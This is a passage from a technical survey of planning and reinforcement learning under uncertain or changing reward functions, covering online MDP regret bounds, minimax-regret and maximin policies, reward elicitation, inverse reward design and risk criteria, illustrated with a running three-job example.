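The stages are connected only if the dynamics are unknown. The agent may then want to explore parts of the environment that have no reward today, because some later reward function may depend on them. Dimitrakakis considers two kinds of opponent. "Nature" draws each reward function from a fixed distribution, which makes the whole process one large MDP whose state includes the current reward function. An adversary places the reward on the sequences of states where the agent's ignorance of the dynamics will hurt it most. For a game with a reward-free first stage followed by one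 adversarial stage, Dimitrakakis argues that the agent should learn as much as possible about the dynamics in the first stage. His proof bounds the loss in terms of the information that a further run would still provide, so it supports this advice only if learning more in the first stage leaves less to learn afterwards.

In simulations on randomly generated environments, he compared a greedy agent, which plans for the current stage using its current estimates, with two agents that explore. One favours policies whose value is still uncertain, and the other plans for a model drawn at random from its beliefs. Against the adversary, the greedy agent's regret grew in proportion to the number of stages, while the exploring agents' regret grew slowly. Against nature, none of them lost much and exploration brought no advantage, because the constantly changing goals made even the greedy agent move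 throughout the environment.

### Following a reward that moves

*Orienteering Problem with Uncertain Time-Varying Rewards* (Endo, Honda and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees the present rewards and can forecast later ones, but less accurately the further ahead it looks. In an orienteering problem, an agent with limited time chooses a route through a set of places to collect as much reward as possible. Here the agent is a service robot in a building, and the reward at each place is the number of people there when it arrives. People move between places according to a Markov chain with transition matrix P. The robot doesn't know P, but it has an estimate P̂ from past observations. If the row vector r holds the current number of people at each place, which the robot can see, the forecast for n steps ahead is r·P̂ⁿ.

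The study compares three planners. The one-step planner goes to the place with the highest forecast for the moment it would arrive. The offline planner computes a whole route from the numbers at the start and keeps to it. The adaptive planner computes a whole route and recomputes it with fresh numbers at every stop.

Endo and colleagues prove three results about these planners. The first, that the adaptive planner is optimal if P̂ equals P, is too strong. At each stop this planner looks for the best fixed route given its present forecasts, so it does not account for the benefit of reacting to what it sees later. For example, suppose a person will enter one of two rooms with equal probability and stay there. A robot with time for two moves can go to the corridor between the rooms, see which one the person has entered, and follow. Or it can spend both moves reaching a third room, where someone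 else will be with probability 0.6. Every fixed route through the corridor has an expected reward of 0.5, so the adaptive planner heads for the third room, although going to the corridor would guarantee a reward of 1. It makes the same mistake as an agent that plans for the mean reward when it could wait and learn the true one.

The second result says that the shortfall from the optimum is at most

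2 · r_max · T_max · √( ln(2|V|²/δ) / (2|D|) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where r_max is the largest reward at any place, T_max the time limit, |V| the number of places and |D| the number of observed movements behind P̂. The proof uses the first result, so it limits the error from estimating P but not the error from ignoring later observations. According to the third result, the adaptive planner's advantage over the offline planner is at most r_max · T_max · √(N ln|V|)/2, where N is the number of people whose movements are random. Endo and colleagues take this to suggest that the advantage grows with randomness, but an upper limit can't establish that by itself.

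The experiments support replanning. In 100 simulated cases, with 20 pedestrians, 13 places and a limit of 240 seconds, the adaptive planner collected the most reward in 64 cases, the offline planner in 25 and the one-step planner in 11. On average, they fell short of a planner that used recorded future movements by 2.1%, 8.9% and 22.5%, respectively. A robot that used no forecast and went wherever the most people currently were did worst. The adaptive planner's advantage over the offline planner was larger where the numbers varied more, although the correlation was weak (0.29), and in one cramped building the offline planner won by 241 to 193. The offline planner again suffers from ageing information, because its forecasts for distant times converge to the same long-run averages. It therefore calculates little gain from moving, and in some runs it went back and forth between a few places.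 Since the simulated pedestrians choose their destinations by a Markov chain, as the planners assume, the results may overstate how well all three forecasting planners would do with a real crowd.

### Arbitrary sequences

If the reward functions follow no known pattern, the agent has no belief to update and can't compute an expected return. It can still aim to do nearly as well as some standard that one can evaluate afterwards. In an online MDP the transition probabilities are known, an opponent chooses a reward function rₜ at each step, and the agent sees the whole of rₜ after it has acted, including the rewards for actions it did not take. The usual standard is the best fixed policy in hindsight, meaning the single policy that would have collected the most over the actual sequence of reward functions. The regret after T steps is

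Regret(T) = max over π of E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ^π, aₜ^π) ] − E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the superscript π marks the states and actions that would have occurred under policy π. There is no discounting. If the regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step falls to zero.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, gave efficient algorithms with sublinear regret, building on a result they first published in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004). They start from the problem of learning from expert advice, in which there are no states and the agent repeatedly picks one of several experts to follow. A standard solution keeps a weight for each expert, picks experts with probability proportional to weight, and raises the weights of those that did well. Their method runs a copy of such a rule in every state, with the actions as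 the experts. With exponential weights, the update is

wₜ₊₁(s, a) = wₜ(s, a) · exp( η · Qₜ(s, a) )

where η is a small learning rate. Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, if rₜ were to stay in force, measured relative to the policy's long-run average reward. Using Q and not the immediate reward takes account of where each action leads.

It is not obvious that separate learners in separate states should produce a good policy overall. They do because of an identity for long-run average rewards. For any policy π,

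ρₜ(π) − ρₜ(πₜ) = Σₛ d^π(s) · [ Qₜ(s, π) − Qₜ(s, πₜ) ]

where ρₜ is the long-run average under rₜ, πₜ the agent's current policy, d^π(s) the long-run share of time that π spends in state s, and Qₜ(s, π) the value of choosing the first action by π. The bracket is the loss of the learner in state s at step t. Since π is fixed, its shares d^π(s) are the same at every step, so the total loss is a weighted average of the learners' own regrets. Each of these is of order √(T ln|A|), multiplied by the range of Q, where |A| is the number of actions. The number of states does not appear. If π could change over time, the weights would change with it, and this argument would fail.

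In a simple case, the three-job process restarts every morning, so the agent does one job a day and learns each evening what all three would have paid. Waiting pays nothing and can be ignored. There is one state, and Q can be taken as the day's pay. After 50 days of R1 and 50 of R2, the totals are 500 for A, 300 for B and 400 for C. With η = 0.01, the agent then takes A with probability 0.67, B with 0.09 and C with 0.24. As the totals move further apart, it takes A nearly every day.

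### The role of mixing time

The identity concerns long-run averages, while the agent collects its rewards from the states it actually visits. Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards*, set out the regret as a sum of three parts, a division they credit to Even-Dar and colleagues:

- the difference between what the best fixed policy collects and its long-run average;
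- the difference between the long-run averages of that policy and of the agent's policies;
- the difference between the agent's long-run averages and what it collects.

The learning rule controls the middle part. The other two are small if the starting state soon stops having much effect. The standard assumption is that, for some number τ called the mixing time, one step under any policy multiplies the distance between any two distributions over states by at most e^(−1/τ), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. Then the distribution over states under the best fixed policy settles within about τ steps. Under the agent's policy it never quite settles, because the weights keep changing, but if they change slowly, it stays close to the current policy's stationary distribution.

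Some assumption of this kind is necessary. For example, the agent's first action might take it into one of two workshops that it can never leave, one of which gives a reward of 1 a day and the other nothing. If an opponent chooses the rewarding workshop at random in advance, the agent can't know which to enter and can't switch once it finds out, so over T days it earns T/2 less on average than the best fixed policy.

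Rivera Cardoso and colleagues give the bound of Even-Dar and colleagues as order τ + τ²√(T ln|A|). Their own method replaces the separate learners with one optimisation over occupancy measures, in the form that counts long-run shares of time. After each step it chooses the occupancy measure that would have done best against all reward functions so far, with an added entropy term that keeps it from changing abruptly. The resulting bound is of order

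τ + √( τ · T · (ln|S| + ln|A|) ) · ln T

where |S| is the number of states. They describe this as better by a factor of τ^(3/2), which leaves out the new logarithms. With a mixing time of 10, 4 actions, 1,000 states and a million steps, the two expressions are about equal (118,000 and 126,000, leaving constants aside). With a mixing time of 100, the older bound is far above the total reward at stake and the newer one is about 400,000, so the gain is for processes that mix slowly.

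No method can make regret grow much more slowly with T. Even with a single state, the worst-case regret must be of order √(T ln|A|). In the daily version of the example, suppose the opponent chooses R1 with probability 0.4 each day. A and C then both average 4 and B averages 3.6, so no agent can expect more than 4 a day. But over T days either A or C will come out ahead by luck, and the total reward of the better one exceeds 4T by about 2√T on average.

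Rivera Cardoso and colleagues also treat processes with too many states to list. They restrict the occupancy measures to combinations of d given features, so the computation per step depends on d instead of |S|. The agent's regret is still of order √T up to logarithms, but only relative to policies that the features can express. They cite a regret guarantee of order T^(2/3) for an agent that sees only the rewards it collects, not the whole reward function. Even-Dar and colleagues had already shown that the problem becomes computationally hard if the opponent can also change the transition probabilities.

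### Comparison with a changing policy

An agent can have low regret against the best fixed policy and still earn less than it could. If R1 and R2 alternate every day, the best fixed policy always takes A and averages 5. The weighting rule's average also approaches 5, so it has almost no regret, but an agent that noticed the pattern would average 8. Ideally, we would compare the agent with the best changing policy, which may use a different action at every step.

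Without limits on change, no agent can have sublinear regret by that standard. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between R1 and R2. The agent cannot predict the toss from what it has seen, so its expected reward is at most 5 a day. The best sequence of jobs in hindsight takes A on every R1 day and B on every R2 day, and averages 8 a day, so the expected regret over T days is at least 3T. Because this is an average over all sequences of tosses, the agent's expected regret must be at least 3T on at least one of them. The argument holds for any agent, including one that randomises.

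Sublinear regret becomes possible if the environment changes little in total. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, limit the number of changes to l. Their agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, either of which may change, and estimates both only from its last W steps. A short window gives poor estimates, which cause a loss proportional to T/√W. With a long window, each change spoils the estimates for longer, and up to 2lW steps are lost in all. The best compromise has W proportional to (T/l)^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and gives a regret of order l^(1/3)·T^(2/3), apart from factors for the size of the process. To set W this way, the agent must know l and T in advance.

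Counting changes is a poor measure when they are small and frequent. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the sizes of the changes. For rewards between 0 and 1 the variation is

V = Σₜ max | rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a) |

with the maximum over all states and actions and with rₜ as the mean reward at step t, plus a similar term for the transition probabilities. Their agent discards its data and starts again on a schedule that depends on V, and its regret is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), again apart from size factors and logarithms. No method can improve on this dependence on V and T. If the pay for job A drifts by a thousandth of the scale every day for 10,000 days, there are about 10,000 changes but V is only 10. The expression based on l comes to 10,000, which is no better than losing everything every day, and the one based on V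 comes to 1,000.

If we divide all pay in the coin-toss example by 10 to fit the scale, each change between R1 and R2 adds 1 to V. The reward function changes on about half the days, so V is about T/2 and the bound grows in proportion to T, as it must. The same is true of Markov switching at any constant rate. With e = 0.1, an agent that knows the model and has seen today's reward function can expect 7.2 from tomorrow's job, while the best changing policy in hindsight gets 8. By this standard the agent loses 0.8 a day, even though no policy can do better without foreseeing the switches.

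## Worst-case and regret criteria

An agent that has a set of candidate reward functions but no probabilities for them can't compute a mean reward. Even if it has probabilities, its owner may not trust them, or may want a guaranteed limit on how bad the outcome can be. The planner can then look for a policy with a guarantee that holds whichever candidate is right. In what follows, the reward function is fixed, and the agent may ask questions about it before acting but learns nothing about it while acting.

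### Maximin return and minimax regret

Let U be the set of candidate reward functions, f the occupancy measure of a policy, and f·r the policy's expected return under reward function r. A maximin planner chooses the policy whose worst return is highest:

max over f of min over r in U of f·r

A minimax-regret planner first computes each policy's regret under each candidate, with g ranging over all policies:

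Regret(f, r) = max over g of (g·r) − f·r

It then chooses the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over f of max over r in U of Regret(f, r)

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* traces this criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

In the three-job example, the criteria rank the policies as follows.

| Policy | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Worst return | Worst regret | Mean return |
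|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A with probability 0.4, C with 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

A maximin planner takes C, which guarantees 4. A minimax-regret planner randomises between A and C, and a planner that uses the mean reward takes A. If R1 is right, C earns 4 and A would have earned 10, but this loss of 6 counts against C only under the regret criterion.

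### Why randomising helps

Taken alone, A and C each have a maximum regret of 6, A under R2 and C under R1. An agent that takes A with probability q and C otherwise has an expected regret of 6(1 − q) under R1 and 2 + 4q under R2. Both equal 3.6 at q = 0.4.

No policy can do better. If an opponent picks R1 with probability 0.4, the expected regret is 3.6 for A and C and 4 for B, so every policy has a regret of at least 3.6 under one candidate or the other. At this probability, A and C also have the same mean payoff, 4. The minimax-regret planner therefore behaves like a mean-reward planner with the least favourable belief that breaks the tie between A and C in one particular way.

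With a single known reward function, randomising has no advantage, because the return is linear in f and some deterministic policy always reaches the maximum. Minimising the worst regret can require randomising, because the worst regret is the largest of several linear functions of f, and its minimum can be at a mixture. Maximin return can also require randomising. If C's return were 3 instead of 4, the agent could guarantee 3.75 by taking A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8.

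These guarantees are averages over the agent's own random draw. If R2 is right and the draw comes up A, the agent earns nothing and its regret is 6, not 3.6. Someone with 100 such tasks under the same reward function can avoid relying on the draw by assigning exactly 40 to A and 60 to C. If there is only one task, they have to accept average regret as the criterion.

### Rewards known only within limits

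An imprecise-reward MDP consists of a CMP and a region of possible reward functions described by linear inequalities. For example, the agent may know that the reward is between 0 and 10 for A, between 0 and 6 for B, and exactly 4 for C. R1 and R2 are then two corners of the region, and each criterion's optimal policies are unchanged.

Maximin is easy to compute when each reward has its own interval. Occupancy measures are never negative, so every policy does worst when each reward is at its lower end, and an ordinary MDP solver can plan for that reward function. Regret is harder to compute because the worst reward function depends on the policy. It is high where some rival policy goes more often and low where the policy itself goes more often, so the adversary has to choose the rival and the rewards together. The planner also cannot work backwards one stage at a time, as in ordinary dynamic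 programming. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation*, that would give the adversary too much power by letting it set the rewards differently at each stage.

A finite list of candidate reward functions is easy to handle. The planner solves one MDP per candidate to find the best returns, then solves a single linear program with one constraint per candidate. For a region of reward functions, the largest regret occurs at a corner, so the planner could in principle list the corners. But a region defined by 50 separate intervals has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

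The method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* avoids listing the corners by constraint generation:

1. Keep a short list of reward functions, each with the return of its best policy.
2. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret over this list, by a linear program.
3. Search the whole region for the reward function at which this policy has the most regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the value from step 2, stop. Otherwise add the new reward function to the list and return to step 2.

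In the version with intervals, suppose the list starts with R1 alone. The best response is A, which has no regret under R1. The search then finds the corner where A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 6, so A's regret is 6. With this corner added to the list, the linear program returns the mixture of A and C, with a regret of 3.6. The search finds no corner where the mixture's regret is higher, so the method stops after two rounds.

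The value from step 2 is never above the true minimax regret and the value from step 3 is never below it, so a planner that stops early can use the gap between them to bound its error. In tests on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, this gap shrank quickly in the first rounds. Step 3 takes the most computation because it solves a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for every state and action. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the search much faster, and the average error in the minimax regret stayed well under 10%. However, the result is then only a lower bound, so the planner no longer has a guarantee on its error.

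### Nondominated policies

The search in step 3 becomes simpler if the planner knows in advance which rival policies could matter. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the region. The opponent needs only nondominated policies, because the best rival for any reward function it picks is optimal for that function. For each nondominated policy, the planner can solve a small linear program to find the reward function at which that policy most outperforms the planner's own. On MDPs with 3 to 7 states, Regan and Boutilier found that this took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer search.

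A, B and C are all nondominated on the straight line between R1 and R2, since C is best at some points along it. Some mixture of nondominated policies is guaranteed to minimize maximum regret only if U includes the points between its corners. If U contains only R1 and R2, C is never best, yet the minimax-regret policy takes it 60% of the time.

Regan and Boutilier find the nondominated policies with an algorithm called πWitness, which they adapted from a method for POMDPs. It starts with the optimal policy for any one reward function in the region. For each policy on its list, it considers every deviation in which the agent takes a different action in one state and then follows the policy. It solves a linear program to search for a reward function under which the deviation beats every policy found so far. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function, adds the optimal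 policy to the list, and repeats the search. When no deviation from any listed policy succeeds, the list is complete, because some deviation of this kind always improves a policy that is not optimal for a given reward function.

Starting from R1, πWitness finds A. Deviating to B gives the largest gain over A at R2, so πWitness adds B. Deviating to C gives the largest gain over both A and B at the point three eighths of the way from R2 to R1, so πWitness adds C. It then finds nothing more to add.

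A footnote in da Silva and Costa's *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs* corrects the published formula for a deviation. The original formula changes the distribution of the starting state as well as the action. With two equally likely starting states, it would start the process in the state under examination three quarters of the time, so the comparison with other policies would be unfair.

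The running time of πWitness is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the number of nondominated policies. That number can be very large: up to |A|^|S|, as Oh and Kim note, which is every deterministic policy. In practice it depends much more on how many separate quantities determine the reward than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as Regan and Boutilier increased the states from 4 to 64. With 64 states and more reward parameters, they obtained these averages:

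| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often enough. Suppose that, for every reward function in the region, the best listed policy comes within ε of the best policy overall. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then at most ε too low, and that the chosen policy's worst regret exceeds the optimum by at most 2ε. The second bound can be tightened to ε, because leaving policies off the list lowers a policy's computed worst regret by at most ε, and the minimax regret computed from a partial list can't exceed the minimax regret computed from the full one. On MDPs with 256 states and 6 reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but the planner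 can do this once, beforehand, and each later regret computation took less than half a second.

Oh and Kim's algorithm searches the same set differently. The region divides into cells, one for each nondominated policy, and the algorithm moves from a cell to its neighbours by crossing the boundaries between them. Each crossing requires a linear program whose size does not depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of policies. On MDPs with 64 states and 3 reward parameters, an approximate version came within 5% of the minimax regret in 22 seconds, while πWitness took 357 seconds. The approximate version kept 442 policies, compared with 50 for πWitness, because it had no rule for finding the most useful ones first.

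Da Silva and Costa treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected totals of the features that determine the reward. If the two features are the returns under R1 and R2, the jobs are the points (10, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4), and the nondominated policies are the corners of the outer boundary. Their algorithm starts with a small shape inside this boundary and pushes its faces outwards. With 50 states, it took at most a quarter as long per policy as a modified πWitness and found policies of similar quality. The number of faces grows exponentially with the number of features, so with 10 features Da Silva and Costa examined only some of the faces at each step.

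### Asking about the reward

Minimax regret also measures how much a planner could still gain from learning more about the reward, so it can guide questions to the person whose preferences the reward represents. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation* uses bound queries, which ask whether the reward for some state and action is at least b. Either answer, yes or no, rules out part of the region of possible reward functions. People find such numbers hard to judge, so the planner can instead offer a choice between the outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. For example, if the reward for job A is between 0 and 10, the query "is A worth at least 5?" becomes a choice between A and a lottery with equal chances of outcomes worth 10 and 0.

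In the example with intervals, this query reduces the minimax regret from 3.6 to 0.91 if the answer is yes and to 1.67 if it is no. After a yes, the reward for A is between 5 and 10, and the agent takes A with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11. After a no, it takes C with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* compares two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest interval and sets b at its midpoint. "Current solution" multiplies the width of each state-action pair's interval by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the opponent's policy, takes that action in that state, and asks about the pair with the largest product. Suppose a job E also paid somewhere between −20 and 3. The first rule would ask two questions about E before it asked about A, although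 no answer could make E worth taking, since C pays 4 for certain. The second rule would never ask about E.

Experiments compared both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the planner found a policy that it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 queries on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It did not need to know much of the reward function precisely, since the reward intervals still had 68% of their original total width at the end. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

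Another test used a small computing system that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the planner chose queries using maximin policies instead, the queries covered 68% of the pairs and left more regret. Maximin works poorly here because it directs queries to actions that the cautious policy already takes. In the three-job example, that policy takes C, whose reward is known, so the current-solution rule would give every possible question a weight of zero.

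Querying the user is practical only if the planner can finish its computation between queries. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, keep the list of nondominated policies short enough to compute regret in at most one second. Each answer shrinks the region of possible rewards, and the planner removes policies that are no longer optimal anywhere in it. It adds others during the ten seconds the user spends thinking. The error from a partial list is largest at a corner of some policy's cell, the region of rewards where that policy is the best on the list. The planner therefore solves the MDP at such corners, which bounds its error at every stage, and adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error.

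The test case was a system that prompts people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. A caregiver would have to weigh progress against delay and intrusive prompts, and the reward had 12 unknown parameters. With a list that changed during the questioning, regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 queries and to zero after about 60. With a fixed list of the same kind, regret took almost 35 queries to reach 20% and then stalled at about 18%, because the list's fixed error kept it from falling further.

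All these experiments used simulated users who answered without error from a known reward function. Each answer to a bound query permanently removes part of the region, so one wrong answer can exclude the true reward function and invalidate the guarantee. A planner that assigns probabilities to both reward functions and wrong answers can instead weigh each answer by how likely it is to be correct.

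Which kind of user feedback works best also depends on whether the aim is a guarantee or a good policy for the particular user. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, compared bound queries with advice, in which the user looks at the planner's policy and names the best action in some state. In 50 simulations on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, bound queries reduced worst-case regret quickly. Advice did not reduce it quickly, but was faster than bound queries at reducing regret under the user's actual reward function. Fewer than ten pieces of advice, each given after the planner had revised its policy, gave better results than an average of 17 given all at once.

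The worst-case regret in these results was higher with advice than with no information, even though removing candidate reward functions can never raise the minimax regret. The increase must come from how the regret was computed or measured, so the comparison under the user's own reward function is more useful.

### A designed reward as evidence

The region in an imprecise-reward MDP contains every reward function that the user's answers have not ruled out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start instead from a complete reward function that a designer wrote with certain environments in mind. In inverse reward design, they call this function the proxy and treat it only as evidence about the true reward function.

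They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with true weights w. The designer picks a proxy w̃ and imagines how an agent would behave if it pursued that proxy in the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of this behaviour. The more true reward the behaviour earns, the more likely the designer is to choose the proxy that leads to it:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

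The number β expresses how good the designer is at the task. Z(w) is the sum, or integral, of the same exponential over every proxy that the designer could have written, each with the feature totals it leads to. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the proxy is then proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose a designer tests an agent in a process with only jobs A and C, and writes a proxy that makes it take A. If the only alternative was a proxy that would have made it take C, the probability of the designer's choice is exp(β·r(A)) divided by exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(C)). With β = 0.1, this is 0.65 under R1 and 0.40 under R2, so the probability of R1 rises from 0.5 to 0.62. With β = 1, it rises to 0.98. The calculation doesn't use the reward for B, so two candidate reward functions that differ only in that reward keep the same relative probabilities as before, even if the proxy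 gives an exact figure for B.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sum over a random sample of proxies or replace Z(w) with a quantity from inverse reinforcement learning. The replacement amounts to planning in the training environment with the proxy and treating the result as β expert demonstrations.

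The grid-world experiment, Lavaland, repeats the example with lava in place of B, which covers 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The measure was how often the robot's route touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it has two sets of sensors that agree on the training maps, but on the test maps one set reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava. One that treats the proxy as evidence has no reason to trust one set of sensors over the other, so it goes to the target that both sets recognize.

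In a harder version, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers per square whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and had forgotten that lava might exist. Inverse reward design worked about as well as in the simple version when the proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers, but every method did worse when the proxy used the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the inference had to recover the reward and its uncertainty from information the classifier had distorted.

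In all versions, the robot planned for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior, so the experiments test the inference and the cautious planning together.

### One worst case or many

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider two ways to plan for the worst. The planner can apply one worst reward function to the whole trajectory, which means choosing the trajectory that maximises

min over w of Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)

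Or it can take the worst reward function separately at every step, and maximise

Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ)

In a version of the three-job example, the agent does two jobs in a row without discounting. Doing A and then B pays 10 under R1 and 6 under R2, so it guarantees 6 if one reward function holds throughout. If an opponent can choose again before each job, it picks R2 for A and R1 for B, and the guarantee is 0. Doing C twice guarantees 8 under either assumption, so it is the best plan under both. If C paid only 2.5, doing it twice would guarantee 5. A and then B would then be the best plan if the reward function is fixed, but doing C twice would still be best if the opponent can choose again before each job.

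A planner can assume a single worst-case reward function throughout, which suits a reward that is unknown but fixed, or a new worst case at each step, which suits a reward that may change arbitrarily. The stepwise rule is too pessimistic for a fixed reward because it protects the agent against combinations of rewards that can't occur. But it is much easier to compute, since the planner only has to give each state its lowest reward among the candidates and solve an ordinary MDP. With a single worst case, the objective can't be split into separate rewards for each state, so the planner needs a larger linear program. The two rules coincide when each state's reward varies independently within its own interval, because setting every reward to its lower end then gives a valid candidate that is also the worst one at every step.

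Although the reward function in Lavaland is fixed, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a preliminary comparison that the stepwise rule was substantially more reliable. They suggest this is because the planner has only a sample of the posterior. The stepwise rule works if each unfamiliar terrain gets a bad reward from at least one function in the sample, whereas the other rule needs a single function that gives all of them bad rewards.

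The difference can be large. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward function independently gives each terrain a terrible reward with probability 1/4. In a sample of 20 functions, the chance that each terrain is terrible under at least one function is 99%, but the chance that some single function makes all three terrible is only 27%. The result therefore supports using the stepwise rule to compensate for small samples, but it does not show that the rule describes a fixed reward better. The advantage should shrink as the sample grows.

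### Where the zero lies

Adding a constant to every policy's return under one candidate reward function doesn't change which policy a mean-reward planner chooses, but it can change a maximin planner's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if we shift the features so that one of two actions has value zero under every candidate, a maximin planner takes that action unless the other is better under every candidate.

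In the three-job example, any job can win this way. The table gives each job's payoff under R1 and R2, minus the payoff of a reference job under the same reward function.

| Reference | Job A | Job B | Job C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0, 0 | −10, 6 | −6, 4 | A |
| Job B | 10, −6 | 0, 0 | 4, −2 | B |
| Job C | 6, −4 | −4, 2 | 0, 0 | C |
| Best job for each candidate | 0, −6 | −10, 0 | −6, −2 | A with 0.4, C with 0.6 |

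The last row is minimax regret. It is the same calculation as maximin, except that returns under each candidate are measured relative to the best return available under it. Adding a constant to a candidate raises the best return by the same amount, so regret does not change. Rescaling a candidate, however, can change the policy chosen. Tripling the rewards in R2, which changes the choice of a mean-reward planner, also makes the minimax-regret planner take C every time.

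Waiting forever is the implicit reference in the original payoffs, since its payoff is 0 under both R1 and R2. This is reasonable if the payoffs are in dollars, but weights inferred from a proxy have no natural zero. Adding the same vector to every trajectory's features multiplies the numerator and Z(w) in the posterior by the same factor, so the evidence doesn't determine where the zero should be.

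Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the starting state a value of zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment, so an uncertain robot tries to behave as it did there. The third subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories. This logarithm is close to the best return when one trajectory has a much higher return than the rest. For the three jobs, it is 10.00 under R1, where the best payoff is 10, and 6.13 under R2, where the best payoff is 6. Planning with the third reference point is therefore close to minimax regret.

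The training behaviour worked best in their comparison. They attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps and usually still having a route like the familiar ones. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. The training behaviour would be a bad default in an environment where it is impossible or dangerous.

The same problem can affect what a user tells the planner. Benavent and Zanuttini let the user name both an action and the outcome that justifies it. A natural choice is the outcome with the largest product of probability and value. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 101. Winning contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 and losing contributes 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, so the user names winning. If we add 101 to all values, the products become 2.01 and 99, and the user would have to name losing, although the decision is the same. Benavent and Zanuttini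 solve this by measuring each outcome's value from that of the worst state, so winning remains the reason whatever constant is added to all values.

### Unfamiliar gains and irrelevant options

Suppose a patch of unfamiliar terrain might be worth 10 or −10 to a robot, and going round it is worth 0. A maximin robot always goes round. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret enters with probability 1/2, because missing a gain of 10 is as bad as suffering a loss of 10. If the possible loss is 90 instead, it still enters with probability 1/10. That may suit an agent choosing between jobs, but few owners would accept a one-in-ten chance of their robot driving into what might be lava. Less extreme criteria, such as conditional value at risk, are based on the worst fraction of cases instead of the single worst case, and they require probabilities.

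Another weakness of minimax regret, which maximin doesn't share, is that adding an option the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose we add a job D that pays −100 under R1 and 8 under R2. The best payoff under R2 rises from 6 to 8, so A now has a regret of 8 under R2 and C has a regret of 4. The agent never takes D, but the probability that it takes A falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its worst regret rises to 4.8. With or without D, a maximin planner would take C and a planner that uses the mean reward would take A. A large MDP has many policies that are excellent under one candidate and terrible under the others, and a minimax-regret planner compares its own policy with all of them.

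## Risk measures and constraints

A planner that uses the mean reward accepts any loss under one candidate reward function if the gains under the others are large enough. A maximin planner considers only the worst candidate. A planner can compromise between these by averaging over the worst part of the distribution, or by maximising the mean while limiting the loss under each candidate.

### The percentile criterion

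For a given policy, the expected return J(π, R) is still a random number when R is unknown. It already averages over the luck of the transitions and over the agent's own random choices, so the only uncertainty left in it is about the reward function. The percentile criterion chooses a policy together with a guarantee y:

max over π and y of y, subject to P( J(π, R) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

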